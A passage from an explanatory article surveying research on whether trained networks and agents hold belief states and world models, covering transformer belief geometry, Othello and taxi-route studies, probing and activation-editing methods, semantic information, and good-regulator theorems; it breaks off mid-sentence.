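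Networks with just two units also learned to predict reward accurately, though their internal states resembled beliefs much less. Reward is a single number, so a network can merge world states that differ in other ways without predicting reward any worse. This suggests that training a network to predict more than reward should bring it closer to a full belief state. Consistent with this, *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (2025) found that, among agents that learn to adapt to new tasks, those with an added module for predicting their observations came closer to ideal beliefs than conventional ones. The task also matters. *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (2025) looked for internal models of a partner in agents that could infer the partner's traits, such as speed at each job, only from its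 behaviour. As the title indicates, such models did not emerge in every setting.

### Belief states in transformers

A transformer can access its whole input, so it doesn't need to carry a belief from one step to the next. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) nevertheless found beliefs in small transformers trained to predict the next symbol. The symbols came from hidden Markov models, which move at random between hidden states and emit a symbol with each move.

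One of their examples shows how beliefs about a source's state can hold more information than is needed to predict the next symbol. The source repeats a cycle of 0, then 1, then a random bit, and the observer does not know where in the cycle it starts. After "01", the next symbol must be the random bit. After "10", it is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. In both cases the next symbol is 0 or 1 with equal probability, but the symbol after that is certain to be 0 in the first case and is 1 three times out of four in the second. A network that tracks beliefs must therefore distinguish the two histories, even though predicting the next symbol does not require it.

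Shai and colleagues tested this with a source that emits two random bits followed by their exclusive-or. The source has 36 belief states, many of which predict the same next symbol. Distances between the transformer's internal states closely matched distances between belief states (R² = 0.95), but matched distances between next-symbol predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). The belief states could be read only from all the layers together. The last layer only has to predict the next symbol, so it can discard other information about the belief state.

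Their best-known result is more striking but weaker as evidence. For a source with three hidden states, each belief is a point in a triangle, and the reachable points form a fractal. A linear readout of the transformer's 64 activations reproduced the fractal, which emerged gradually during training and vanished when the researchers shuffled the beliefs among the inputs. But for this source, the next-symbol probabilities already determine the belief, so the fractal would appear even in a network that represented only those probabilities. This layout still suits a predictor, because contexts with nearby beliefs must have similar futures, as *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) points out.

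Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) moved from toy networks to six openly available language models in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*. They prompted the models with 20,000 letters from each of 40 sources, most of them newly designed. The models gradually learned how each source behaved, and linear probes could then read its belief states with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99.

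Part of this success may come from a record of the last few letters. The main model's predictions were typically about as good as those of a rule based on the last three to five letters. For most types of source, beliefs were also surprisingly easy to decode when each letter depended on at most the one before it. But letters from the full source usually gave higher scores, which a record of one letter cannot explain.

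Representing beliefs about several things at once could require many numbers. In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on the joint behaviour of two simulated agents that responded to each other. If each agent has three hidden states and one agent has two possible actions, a joint belief requires 17 numbers, but two separate beliefs require only 7. The transformers kept the beliefs separate, in different directions of their activations, and a linear probe recovered both almost perfectly. Describing the agents' behaviour in less detail can eliminate this reduction.

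Theory identifies the belief states that an ideal predictor needs. It does not predict how a network will treat sequences that were not in its training data, as *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) notes, so this has to be tested by observing the network's behaviour.

### Do networks merge routes to the same place?

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) develops such a test for worlds with a finite number of states and fixed rules. The test compares the continuations a network allows after different sequences. If two sequences lead to the same state, the network should allow the same continuations after both. If they lead to different states and a continuation is legal in only one of them, the network should allow it only after the sequence that leads to that state.

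Checking whether single moves are legal is not enough to show that an agent models the world. In a version of Connect Four with columns 1,000 discs high, a program that picks a column at random, without tracking the board, makes a legal move in more than 99 percent of states.

The main experiment is the Manhattan taxi route study that Quanta Magazine described. The researchers trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions through a network of 4,580 intersections. They used three training sets: shortest routes, shortest routes under randomly altered street lengths, and random walks.

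| Result, in percent | Shortest routes | Altered shortest routes | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next turn is legal | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Probe finds the current intersection | 91 | 92 | 99 |
| Same continuations after two routes to the same state | 10 | 5 | 50 |
| Finds the continuations that separate two states | 20 | 24 | 100 |
| Valid routes when 1 percent of turns are random detours | 69 | 52 | 99 |

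The first column shows why the difference between a state estimate and a predictive state matters. A probe could usually read the taxi's position from the networks, but the networks rarely treated two routes as equivalent when they led to the same position and the taxi had the same destination. Maps reconstructed from the networks' directions contained streets that could not exist.

The merging test is very strict. It counts a continuation as possible if the network gives each turn a probability above 1 percent, so a turn at 1.1 percent after one route and 0.9 percent after another is a failure. The network trained on random walks failed for half of the states, yet it still produced valid routes 97 percent of the time when detours replaced half of its turns, so the test probably exaggerates how bad its map was.

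Training data had the same effect on Othello networks. A network trained on artificial games passed both tests, while one trained on championship games did badly on both.

### Models of the world, the agent and the two together

The effect of the training data raises the question of what a network's internal states model. Baltieri and colleagues compare the smallest possible models of the environment, of the agent, and of the two coupled. In their example, the environment is the hidden switch. The agent resets it, holds once, and holds a second time only if the reading after the first hold was "on". Then it starts again.

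| What the model predicts | States needed |
|---|---|
| Readings, for any sequence of actions | Infinitely many |
| The agent's actions, for any sequence of readings | 3 |
| The actions and readings that occur when the two interact | 5 |

The environment model has to cover an agent that holds forever. Each further "on" would multiply the odds by nine again, and each new value of the belief would need its own state. The actual agent never holds more than twice in a row, so only five situations arise: about to reset, about to hold with a belief of 0.9 or 0.1, and about to hold again with a belief of 0.988 or 0.5. Limiting the environment model to actions this agent takes shrinks it to six states, one of which stands for any action the agent never takes.

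A network trained only on this agent's experience could predict that experience perfectly with five states, yet predict wrongly if someone held the switch for longer. Its model would look poor when measured against the full environment, although it is the best possible model of its training data.

This partly explains the failures of the taxi network trained on shortest routes. Even a perfect predictor of shortest routes would reject most legal turns, because drivers on shortest routes never make them. It would therefore miss many of the continuations that separate two states, and a detour would take it outside the routes it had learned. But this does not explain why the network failed to merge routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination. The shortest way onward is the same for all of them, so a perfect predictor would have merged them.

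### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) test how a network generalises when it learns something new. They retrain it briefly on a small set of examples whose answers depend only on the state of the world. If the network organises information by state, its answers after retraining should be the same for inputs that correspond to the same state and usually different for inputs that correspond to different states.

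A transformer trained on 10 million simulated solar systems predicted the planets' positions with an R² above 0.9999. When retrained to predict the force on each planet, however, it gave answers that followed no sensible law. The formula that best described them was different for each of five samples of solar systems, and three of the five formulas did not include the distance from the sun. A comparison model that received the true positions, velocities and masses recovered Newton's law every time.

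In Othello, the same method showed that networks tend to group boards by their legal next moves. A network retrained to reconstruct the board often produced one with some pieces wrong but the correct set of legal moves. Its internal states merged boards that a predictive state should keep separate, since two boards with the same legal moves now can have different ones later.

The result for orbits is harder to interpret. Under Kepler's laws, a planet's future path follows from its ellipse and its position on it. A network that stored these would have an excellent predictive state without representing force. Force is also proportional to the planet's own mass, which hardly affects its orbit, so keeping track of mass would do little to improve the network's predictions. The network's failure to learn the force law therefore shows that any transition model it has for orbits is of little help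 in learning that law, but not that it lacks such a model.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace the failure to how the transformer received and used its data. The original study had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin an unrelated starting code, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbours, and did so only roughly. Liu and colleagues instead used continuous coordinates and added noise during training to keep errors from building up. Transformers with access to a long history then fitted ellipses to it. Limiting them to the immediate past led them to develop internal representations of the forces, a shift from summarising the past towards a rule for change. Under Newton's laws, two successive positions are enough to determine the next if the time steps are short.

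### When the agent sees the whole board

An agent that sees everything is the hardest case for R. In chess, the board shows the whole state of the game, apart from a few details such as the right to castle. The sensor state then determines the environment state, so R is zero, even though the fixed weights of a chess network may contain an excellent transition model. R does not detect this model because the network has nothing to remember about the board, and because the rules of chess, like the layout of the traveller's town, never vary and so have no entropy.

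Varying the rules between trials removes the second obstacle. The drifting block now has an arrow painted on it, so each frame shows both the block's cell and its arrow. In half of the trials the block moves the way the arrow points, and in the other half it moves the opposite way. The agent still sees the whole board, but it can no longer tell from a single frame what will happen next. *Belief-State RWKV for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) makes the same point about learning agents in general, that having to cope with new situations can turn a task that looks fully observed into a partially observed one.

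The rule is now a hidden feature of the environment with an entropy of 1 bit. With G for the rule,

I(G;M|S)

is R for that feature. It is zero at the first frame and can reach 1 bit once the agent has seen the block move.

An agent could still produce a high value without knowing the rule. It might store only that the block last moved right, which reveals the rule when combined with a frame that shows an arrow pointing right. The experimenter can exclude this possibility by using a coin toss to set the arrow's direction after each move.

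| Content of M | R for the rule, same arrow | R for the rule, arrow redrawn | Usable by a linear probe, arrow redrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "The block last moved right" or "left" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The previous frame | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| "Blocks move with the arrow" or "against it" | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The agent that stored only a direction fails when the arrow is redrawn. The recorder passes, as it always does, but a linear probe cannot extract the rule from its frames. Only the agent that has worked out the rule scores 1 bit in every column. If that agent can also use the rule, it will correctly predict what a left-pointing arrow does after seeing only a right-pointing one.

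The language models that Balcells and colleagues prompted with letters were in a similar position. Their weights were fixed, so they had to infer from the prompt how each source worked. Probes for one source's beliefs also tended to succeed or fail on another's as the theory predicts, which suggests that the activations contained information about the particular source. In the orbital experiments, by contrast, the masses and starting positions varied but the law of gravity did not. If the law also varied, for example with the force falling with the cube of the distance in some simulated systems, researchers could measure information about it.

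This method requires an agent that has learned to handle more than one set of rules. An agent that has only played ordinary chess will score zero for the rules, however well it knows them, because its training never required its internal state to distinguish them from any others. As with the maps in language models, measuring what its weights contain would require comparing agents trained under different rules.

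## Information that is present versus information that is used

An agent can carry information about its world that does not affect its actions, as in Schossau and colleagues' example of an ignored threat. They also mention the opposite case, an agent that represents nothing and does well using only its sensors. R cannot detect whether an agent uses the information it carries, because its formula, I(E;M|S), does not include the agent's action.

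### An ignored predator

Suppose a predator approaches in half of all trials. The agent sees it briefly before it disappears behind a bush, and then has to either hide or stay in the open. At that point the sensors show only the bush, so S is the same in every trial. E records whether there is a predator, and a "threat bit" in the agent's memory always matches it. Therefore

R = H(E|S) − H(E|S,M) = 1 − 0 = 1 bit

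If the agent always stays in the open, its action is certain, and M has no uncertainty to reduce:

I(A;M|S) = H(A|S) − H(A|S,M) = 0 − 0 = 0 bits

A positive I(A;M|S) would still not show that the agent uses the threat bit, because something else in its memory may determine the action. The table compares five agents that each have a perfect threat bit and one other bit of memory. In one, the other bit records whether the agent is tired. Predators hunt mainly at night, when the agent is usually tired, so this bit matches the threat bit nine times in ten.

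| The agent hides when | R | I(A;M\|S) | I(A;E\|S) | Does flipping the threat bit change the action? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 1 | 0 | 0 | Never |
| A random bit in its memory is 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Never |
| It is tired | 1 | 1 | 0.53 | Never |
| The threat bit is 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Always |
| The threat bit differs from a random bit | 1 | 1 | 0 | Always |

The agent that follows a random bit has an I(A;M|S) of 1 bit, but its actions are unrelated to predators. One could instead measure I(A;E|S), the information that the actions carry about the hidden predator. This measure is right for that agent but wrong for two others. The tired agent's actions carry 0.53 bits about the predator, even though the threat bit does not affect them. The threat bit affects every action of the last agent, but those actions are unrelated to the predator.

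Only the last column identifies the agents that use the threat bit, and filling it in requires an experiment. The 2025 criteria of Li and colleagues include a causal condition because a probe can find a world model in a part of the network that does not affect the output.

### Knocking out nodes

The simplest experiment is to disable a node and see whether behaviour changes. Hintze and Adami (2023), in *Detecting Information Relays in Deep Neural Networks*, describe several ways this can mislead. If two nodes store the same information, disabling either one may have no effect. Conversely, adding noise to a node that carries no information can disrupt the output.

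The effect of disabling a node also depends on the value that replaces its output. Suppose a node's value is 1 for every input, so it carries no information about the input. Forcing it to 1 changes nothing, but forcing it to −1 may change the network's output a great deal. Hintze and Adami set disabled nodes to 0, which is equivalent to cutting their connections, but admit that this can also have undesirable effects.

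The last agent in the table hides from only half of the predators because the random bit scrambles its response. If an experimenter fixes the random bit at 0, the agent follows its threat bit and hides from every predator. Knocking out a node can therefore improve performance, even when that node contains no information about the world.

A knockout also removes all the information a node carries. If one node carries information about both predators and food, a change in behaviour does not show which of the two the agent was using.

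### Relay information

Hintze and Adami propose a measure of how much information passes from a network's input to its output through a chosen set of nodes. Let E be a feature of the input, A the output, M₁ the chosen nodes and M₀ all the other hidden nodes. The relay information is

I_R = I(E;A;M₁|M₀) = I(E;A|M₀) − I(E;A|M₀,M₁)

In a network with one hidden layer, all information reaches the output through that layer. Once every hidden node is known, the input adds no information about the output, so the last term is zero. Relay information is then I(E;A|M₀), the information the output gives about the feature when the other nodes are already known. If an agent's actions also depend directly on its sensors, one would have to condition on S as well.

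This measure gives the right answer for the threat bit in all five agents. The bit's relay information is 0 in the first three and 1 bit in the last two, including the agent with the scrambled response. But the measure fails for the tiredness bit, which scores zero even though it determines every action of the third agent. Once the threat bit is known, that agent's actions give no further information about the predator. Similarly, if an agent kept two copies of the threat bit and read only one, each copy alone would score zero.

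Hintze and Adami tested the measure on handwritten-digit classifiers with 20 hidden nodes. They trained one network on all ten digits. As a control, they built another from ten small networks, each with two hidden nodes and trained to recognize a single digit, so they knew in advance which nodes should matter for which digit.

Twenty nodes have more than a million possible subsets, so Hintze and Adami used a search that repeatedly drops the node that contributes least. The search took about 30 seconds instead of 24 hours, and fewer than 0.9 percent of sets relayed more information than the ones it found.

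Relay information explained at least 75 percent of the variance in the effects of knockouts in the control network, compared with at least 45 percent in the ordinary one. Hintze and Adami attribute the weaker relationship to information being spread over many nodes. They also rounded each node's activation to one of two values, which can hide information that the network uses. Both problems are likely to arise with large trained networks.

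### Erasing a feature

Information about one feature is often spread over many nodes, and each node may carry information about many features. Researchers can then try to erase the feature and leave the nodes in place. Yanai Elazar and colleagues introduced a method for this in 2021, called amnesic probing:

1. Train a linear probe to read the feature from the network's activations.
2. Remove the direction that the probe uses from the activations.
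3. Repeat until no linear probe does better than guessing.
4. Let the network continue its computation with the altered activations, and measure how much its predictions change.

In the language model BERT, the accuracy with which a probe could decode a feature did not predict how much the model's performance dropped when the feature was removed. A high probe score is therefore poor evidence that a network uses a feature.

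The method can also produce false positives. Suppose an experimenter tries to erase information about the predator from the memory of the agent that hides when tired. Removing the threat bit is not enough, because a probe can still predict the predator from tiredness 90 percent of the time. The procedure therefore removes the tiredness bit too, and the agent's behaviour changes. The experimenter might then wrongly conclude that the agent was using its threat bit. Removing the same number of random directions helps control for general damage, but it would not reveal this mistake.

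Erasure can also fail by leaving a feature available to the model. A linear probe cannot find a feature that two nodes encode as an exclusive-or, so the procedure would leave it in place. A transformer can also recompute an erased feature from its input in a later layer.

### Setting a false value

A stronger test is to replace the agent's internal state in one situation with its state from another. If an experimenter changes a stored "no predator" to "predator", an agent that uses the threat bit should hide. This lets the experimenter predict a specific change in behaviour, rather than just worse performance, which is usually all that can be predicted from a knockout or an erasure.

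The test is most convincing when the agent has many possible actions. With only two, a damaged agent will often choose the predicted one by chance. It is much less likely to produce a long list of actions that are all correct for a world that does not exist.

Even so, changing the activations may affect other features that share them, or create a combination of activations that never occurs in normal use. A large change may also bypass the supposed world model and influence the output directly. A successful change shows that the network can use the altered state, but not that it relies on that state in every situation.

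### False boards in Othello

The best-known experiment of this kind involves the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer to predict moves from lists of earlier moves, without giving it the board or the rules.

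After the network was trained on 20 million artificial games, the move it rated most likely was illegal 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent before training. To rule out memorization, the researchers trained another network on data that left out every game starting with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate on ordinary games was 0.02 percent.

A nonlinear probe read the contents of each square from the trained network with an error rate of 1.7 percent, compared with about 26 percent for an untrained network. Linear probes never got below 20 percent, even on the trained network. This raised the concern that the nonlinear probe was itself computing the board from a record of moves. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also notes this concern.

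The researchers then altered the activations until the probe classified one square as holding a disc of the other colour. They edited several layers in succession because later layers otherwise partly reversed the change. They compared the N legal moves on the altered board with the network's N most likely moves, and counted the legal moves that were missing from the network's list and the illegal moves that were included.

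Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the Othello network encodes discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. A linear probe was up to 99.6 percent accurate with these labels, compared with about 75 percent with black and white. This gave them a simpler way to alter the network's internal representation of the board, by adding a fixed vector for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the activations.

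| Change to the internal board | Average errors without the edit | Average errors with the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Disc changes colour, in a position that legal play can reach | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Disc changes colour, in a position that legal play cannot reach | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Disc changes colour, by adding a vector | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Disc disappears, by adding a vector | 2.73 | 0.02 |

These results are strong evidence that the network uses its internal board. The vector added for a square is the same in every game, but its correct effect on the legal moves depends on the discs on other squares. The vector alone therefore cannot determine the correct legal moves, so the network must combine it with the rest of the board. The unreachable positions also make memorization an unlikely explanation.

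But the network apparently has several ways to find legal moves, and using the board is only one of them. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, earlier layers sometimes had the correct legal moves before the complete board could be read. This became more common towards the end, when most squares are full and simpler rules may suffice. Edits to the board still worked in these endgames, with an average of 0.11 errors.

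### What later Othello studies changed

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game. With the full set of artificial games, fewer than 0.1 percent of the models' next moves were illegal, but error rates were between 2.8 and 6.2 percent when they had to produce two moves in a row. Yuan and Søgaard found that the models' internal states could be mapped closely onto one another, and consider this stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier probes. The similarity shows that the result is not peculiar to one network. The earlier edits remain better evidence that models use their internal states, because similarity between states does not show that they are used.

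Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained transformers on pairs of games with different rules. In one variant, trapped discs disappear instead of changing colour. Vectors from a probe trained on one game altered the network's internal board for the other game almost as effectively as vectors from a probe trained on that other game. The networks therefore seem to use much of the same board representation for both games.

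In the same study, Chawla and colleagues found a mechanism in the middle layers that identifies which game is being played. By changing its activity, they could control which set of rules the network applied to an ambiguous list of moves. This intervention comes closer to testing whether the network uses information about how its world changes, since the earlier edits tested only whether it uses information about the current board.

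Whether an edit succeeds can depend on the editing method. In *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026) edited the latent representations of a transformer that plays chess. Edits based on linear probes succeeded 88 percent of the time, but edits based on sparse autoencoders succeeded only 41 percent of the time. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks activations down into many simpler features, only a few of which are active at once. An edit may therefore fail because of the method, even if the network uses the feature.

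Other work has narrowed the original conclusion. Vafa and colleagues point out that when a probe can read several descriptions of the world from the same activations, it cannot show which one the network uses. Retrained Othello networks tend to group boards by their legal next moves. This is compatible with the successful edits, since the editing experiments measured only the next move. A network could use the board to find legal moves without using it for a different task.

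*From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) reports that the total probability the network gave to illegal moves increased during the game and reached 7.1 percent at move 58. Linear probes could distinguish legal from illegal moves in the network's activations. The researchers also tried to detect illegal moves without labelled examples by measuring how far the activations shifted from one move to the next. Given one illegal and one legal move, this method ranked them correctly about 68 percent of the time, or 75 percent with the best sparse autoencoder. The paper leaves for future work whether changing these activations would make the network break a rule.

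### Maps in the memory of blind agents

Navigation is a better test of memory in the original sense of R, because a robot cannot sense a whole building at once. In 2023, Erik Wijmans and colleagues trained simulated robots to reach a given location in unfamiliar buildings. The robots were "blind", able to sense only their own movement. Their controllers were recurrent networks with no built-in map.

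The agents nevertheless reached their goal about 95 percent of the time. They followed walls, and individual units in their network responded to collisions. Their performance depended on remembering about 1,000 past steps. The researchers could reconstruct rough maps of the free space in each building from the agents' final internal states. The agents tended to "forget" exploratory detours, which suggests that they remembered their movements selectively.

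In another experiment, one agent travelled to a goal, and a second agent then made the same journey from the beginning, starting with the first agent's final internal state. The second agent took shortcuts and avoided the first agent's detours. The first agent's memory therefore contained spatial information that could guide behaviour.

However, the researchers trained the second agent to use these memories. Its success shows that another controller can learn to use the information, much as a probe does, but not that the first agent used it in the same way. The main evidence that the first agent used its memory is that it depended on long histories, which does not show that the map was the part it used. A more direct test would be to add a false wall to an agent's memory and see whether it takes a detour.

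### Plans in a Sokoban agent

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto marked squares. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless move can make a level impossible to solve. The whole board is visible, so R for the current board is zero. An agent can still benefit from an internal plan because working out a good sequence of moves takes computation.

Thomas Bush and colleagues looked for such plans in 2025. Their agent learned by trial and error, with no built-in model of the game or procedure for searching possible moves. Its network had three recurrent layers, which ran three times before each move.

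The researchers trained linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each probe could also predict "never". The predicted directions formed connected routes across the board, so they covered moves well beyond the next one. These plans improved when the agent had extra time to compute before moving. During training, they emerged at about the same time as the agent began to solve more levels when given extra time.

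To test whether the agent used these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a longer one. They added vectors to the network's activations so that its plan contained the longer route, and the agent usually took it. Altering the planned route of a box gave similar results. This is much stronger evidence than the probes alone, which could have been predicting the agent's habits.

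Still, a plan only describes what the agent will do. A network could produce one without a world model that includes a general rule for what happens when the agent pushes a box. In 2025, Mohammad Taufeeque and colleagues partly reverse-engineered a network of the same type and found connections that extend a planned path one square at a time, both forwards and backwards. They concluded that these connections contain a transition model. Together, the two studies make a good case that the agent uses information about how the world changes.

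### Semantic information

Each of these experiments tests a feature that an investigator chose. Artemy Kolchinsky and David Wolpert proposed a more general approach in 2018. They define semantic information as the information about its environment that a system needs to keep existing. They measure it by destroying the correlation between the system and its environment and observing how much this reduces the system's ability to survive.

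Let X be the system's state and E the state of its environment. At the start, their actual joint distribution is p(x,e). The scrambled version is

p(x) p(e)

Each state of the system and each state of the environment is still as common as before, but neither provides any information about the other. One then lets both versions run for some time and compares the system's viability V. Kolchinsky and Wolpert define viability as the negative entropy of the system's later state, because living things maintain a narrow range of states and dead ones decay into many. The value of the information is

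ΔV = V(actual) − V(scrambled)

Suppose the agent that follows its threat bit also stores the wind direction, which does not affect its actions, so it has 2 bits of information about the world. A predator kills the agent unless the agent hides. A living agent has four equally likely states, or 2 bits of entropy, and a dead one has 1,024 equally likely states, or 10 bits.

With its memory intact, the agent always survives and V is −2 bits. When the memory is scrambled, the agent fails to hide from half of the predators and dies in a quarter of all trials. The entropy of its later state is then 0.81 + ¾ × 2 + ¼ × 10 = 4.81 bits. The first term is the uncertainty about whether the agent is alive, and the other two are the entropies of its state when alive and when dead, weighted by their probabilities. ΔV is therefore −2 − (−4.81) = 2.81 bits.

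This is the value of the information. To measure the amount of semantic information, Kolchinsky and Wolpert look for the partial scrambling that removes as much information as possible without reducing viability. In this example, that scrambling removes the wind direction and keeps the threat bit, so 1 of the 2 bits is semantic.

In 2023, Damian Sowinski and colleagues applied the idea to a simulated forager by adding noise to its sensor. The forager's expected lifetime hardly changed until the noise reached a threshold, and then fell sharply. Below that threshold, the forager had more information about its food than it needed to survive.

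An advantage of the method is that scrambling is an intervention, so information that merely correlates with success does not count. But the amount of semantic information depends on how far ahead one looks, and the best partial scrambling is hard to find in large systems. Most trained networks also have no viability to measure. An investigator could use their score on a task instead, but would then be choosing what counts as success. Finally, an agent can use information without needing it to survive. If the wind direction determined which side of the bush the agent hid on, and both sides were equally safe, this information would affect its behaviour but would not be semantic.

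### The smallest controller that fits an agent's behaviour

One can also start from behaviour and ask how little memory could produce it. Nicoletti and Celani (2026), in *Decoding behavior with minimal and interpretable agent models*, fit controllers with a few discrete internal states to records of an agent's observations and actions. Each controller has probabilities for its initial state, for its action in each state, and for its next state given the previous state, action and observation. The method adjusts these probabilities to make the recorded actions as likely as possible. Fitting controllers with different numbers of states shows when adding states stops improving the fit.

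In one test, a simulated agent keeps a running total of a series of digits. Its first action is random, and after that it chooses between two actions depending on whether the total is odd or even. The total contains several bits of information about past digits, but a controller with three states reproduced the behaviour exactly. One state handles the random first action, and the other two record whether the total is odd or even. The agent therefore uses only 1 bit of its memory after the first step.

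In this model, actions depend only on the internal state, so a controller with one state would ignore even its latest observation. A purely reactive agent that hides whenever it sees a predator needs two states, so needing more than one state does not show that an agent uses memory. The test for memory is whether the next state depends on the previous state or action as well as on the latest observation. One state would indicate a reactive agent only if actions could also depend directly on the current observation.

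Nicoletti and Celani then applied the method to real animals. Rats heard clicks from the left and right and received water if they chose the side with more clicks. Controllers with two or three states could not use the clicks, while one with four came close to the rats' performance. It kept a running balance of left and right clicks in which each new click reduced the weight of earlier ones by about 21 percent, so a click lost half its weight after about three more. A fifth state improved the fit by making the controller slower to change its choice.

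In a second experiment, mice chose between two ports that occasionally swapped their chances of delivering water. A model with four internal states reproduced their choices accurately. Related models whose states could not record the animal's own actions failed to explain why mice kept returning to the same port. The mice's behaviour thus depended on memory of their own actions as well as their observations.

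Behaviour cannot reveal information that an agent stores but never uses, so the agent that ignores its threat bit would look the same as one without it. Different controllers can also produce exactly the same behaviour, as Nicoletti and Celani found for a simulated agent that follows a chemical signal. The smallest controller also depends on which situations the data include. An agent that used a map only after a road closed would appear not to need the map if every recorded journey was on open roads.

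The number of states is still informative when a task has clear memory requirements. In another simulation, an agent saw an "up" or "down" signal at the entrance to a corridor and had to turn in that direction at the far end, ignoring misleading signals in between. A controller with five states matched the agent's behaviour exactly. A controller with fewer states could not both remember the first signal and act on it at the right moment.

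## Whether capable agents must carry a world model

Probes and edits examine one trained network at a time, but a theorem can prove that no agent in a whole class could perform well without information about its world. Researchers have looked for such theorems since at least 1970. Their results differ in how much competence they assume. They also differ in whether they place the information in the policy, which is the agent's overall rule for choosing actions, or in the internal state M, where R can detect it.

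### The good regulator theorem

The best-known claim comes from Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (1970). They argued that under very broad conditions, any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be isomorphic with the system it regulates, meaning its structure matches the system's part for part.

In the good regulator theorem's setting, the system's state E varies at random, the regulator responds with an action A, and the two together determine an outcome Z. A successful regulator keeps the entropy H(Z) as low as possible. The standard example, which *a straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* also uses, is a thermostat that measures random changes in the outdoor temperature. Suppose days are either cold or mild. On cold days the high setting heats the room to 20 degrees and the low setting to 15. On mild days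 the high setting heats it to 25 degrees and the low setting to 20. A thermostat that always picks "high" on cold days and "low" on mild ones keeps the room at 20 degrees, so H(Z) is zero.

The proof relies on the concavity of entropy. Suppose a thermostat uses the high setting on some cold days and the low setting on others, so that cold days end at two different temperatures. As more of these days shift from one temperature to the other, the entropy follows a curve that bulges upwards, so it is lowest at one of the two ends, where all cold days end at the same temperature. The best regulator therefore produces the same outcome whenever the system is in a given state. If several actions lead to that outcome, the regulator uses only one of them, because it must also be as simple as possible. Its action is then a fixed function of the system's state, and this function is the "model".

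The good regulator theorem proves much less than its title suggests. *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (johnswentworth, 2023) calls the claim that a good regulator must be a model of its system false if a model means a reconstruction of the system from partial information. The proof shows only that the regulator is equivalent to one that first works out the system's state and then chooses an action. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) adds that the function from states to actions can be a constant. A thermostat stuck on "low" would be a perfect regulator, and would count as a model, if that setting kept a well-insulated room at 20 degrees in any weather. The theorem also does not require memory. The regulator in the proof responds directly to E, so M adds nothing to what its sensors already provide.

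johnswentworth repairs the theorem by making the regulator use its information later. It first receives evidence about the system and has to store a summary. Only afterwards does it learn which of many tasks it faces. If the tasks are varied enough, the smallest summary that allows optimal choices is the probability of each system state given the evidence, which is a belief state. The later theorems about memory use the same idea, that an agent has to keep whatever its future choices may depend on.

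### The internal model principle

Control theory has a stricter result, the internal model principle, which Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved for linear systems in 1976. If a controller completely cancels a lasting disturbance, and still does so when the properties of the system it controls change slightly, it must contain a copy of the process that generates the disturbance.

An engine under a constant load d shows how this works. Let x be the difference between the engine's speed and its target, and u the controller's correction:

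dx/dt = −x + u − d

A controller that responds in proportion to the error, with u = −kx, settles at x = −d/(1 + k), so the engine stays slightly too slow, as an engine with a steam governor does under a heavy load. A controller can instead add up the error over time in an internal variable z, with dz/dt = x and u = −kz. The engine can then settle only at x = 0, with z at −d/k.

This second controller encodes the load in z. Once the engine has settled, the error is zero whether the load is heavy or light, so the sensor reveals nothing about the load, but z takes a different value for each. If the two loads are equally likely, R for the load is therefore 1 bit. In the proportional controller, the remaining error reveals the load, so R is zero.

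z also behaves like the load, because it stays constant when nothing pushes it. A load that rose and fell in a regular wave would require an internal oscillator with the same frequency. So the controller has a state estimate in M and a transition model in its wiring, but both concern only the disturbance and depend on requiring perfect cancellation.

Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025) connect this principle with theories of the mind in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*. They show that the principle's models are a special case of "possibilistic" Bayesian filtering, in which a system tracks which states of the world are possible instead of how probable each one is.

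Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) go further in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, proving that whenever an agent can perform a regulation task, an observer can interpret it as having beliefs about its environment and updating them in response to its sensors. This holds even if the agent has no apparent model, as they note is true of many systems in artificial life. The theorem is this general because it concerns how an observer can consistently describe an agent. It is therefore weaker evidence about the agent's parts than the engine example, where a specific variable stores the load.

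### Extracting a transition model from a policy

The theorem of Richens and colleagues concerns agents that can pursue many goals. It assumes a world with a finite number of states and fixed rules, in which the agent can always get from any state to any other. The agent sees the full state, and its policy takes the history and a goal and returns an action. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as "reach the kitchen, then switch on the dishwasher", or a choice between such sequences. Its depth is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. For every goal of depth up to n, the agent's probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best achievable.

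Let p be the probability that action a in state e leads to state e′. From the agent's choices alone, one can then calculate an estimate of p with an error of at most

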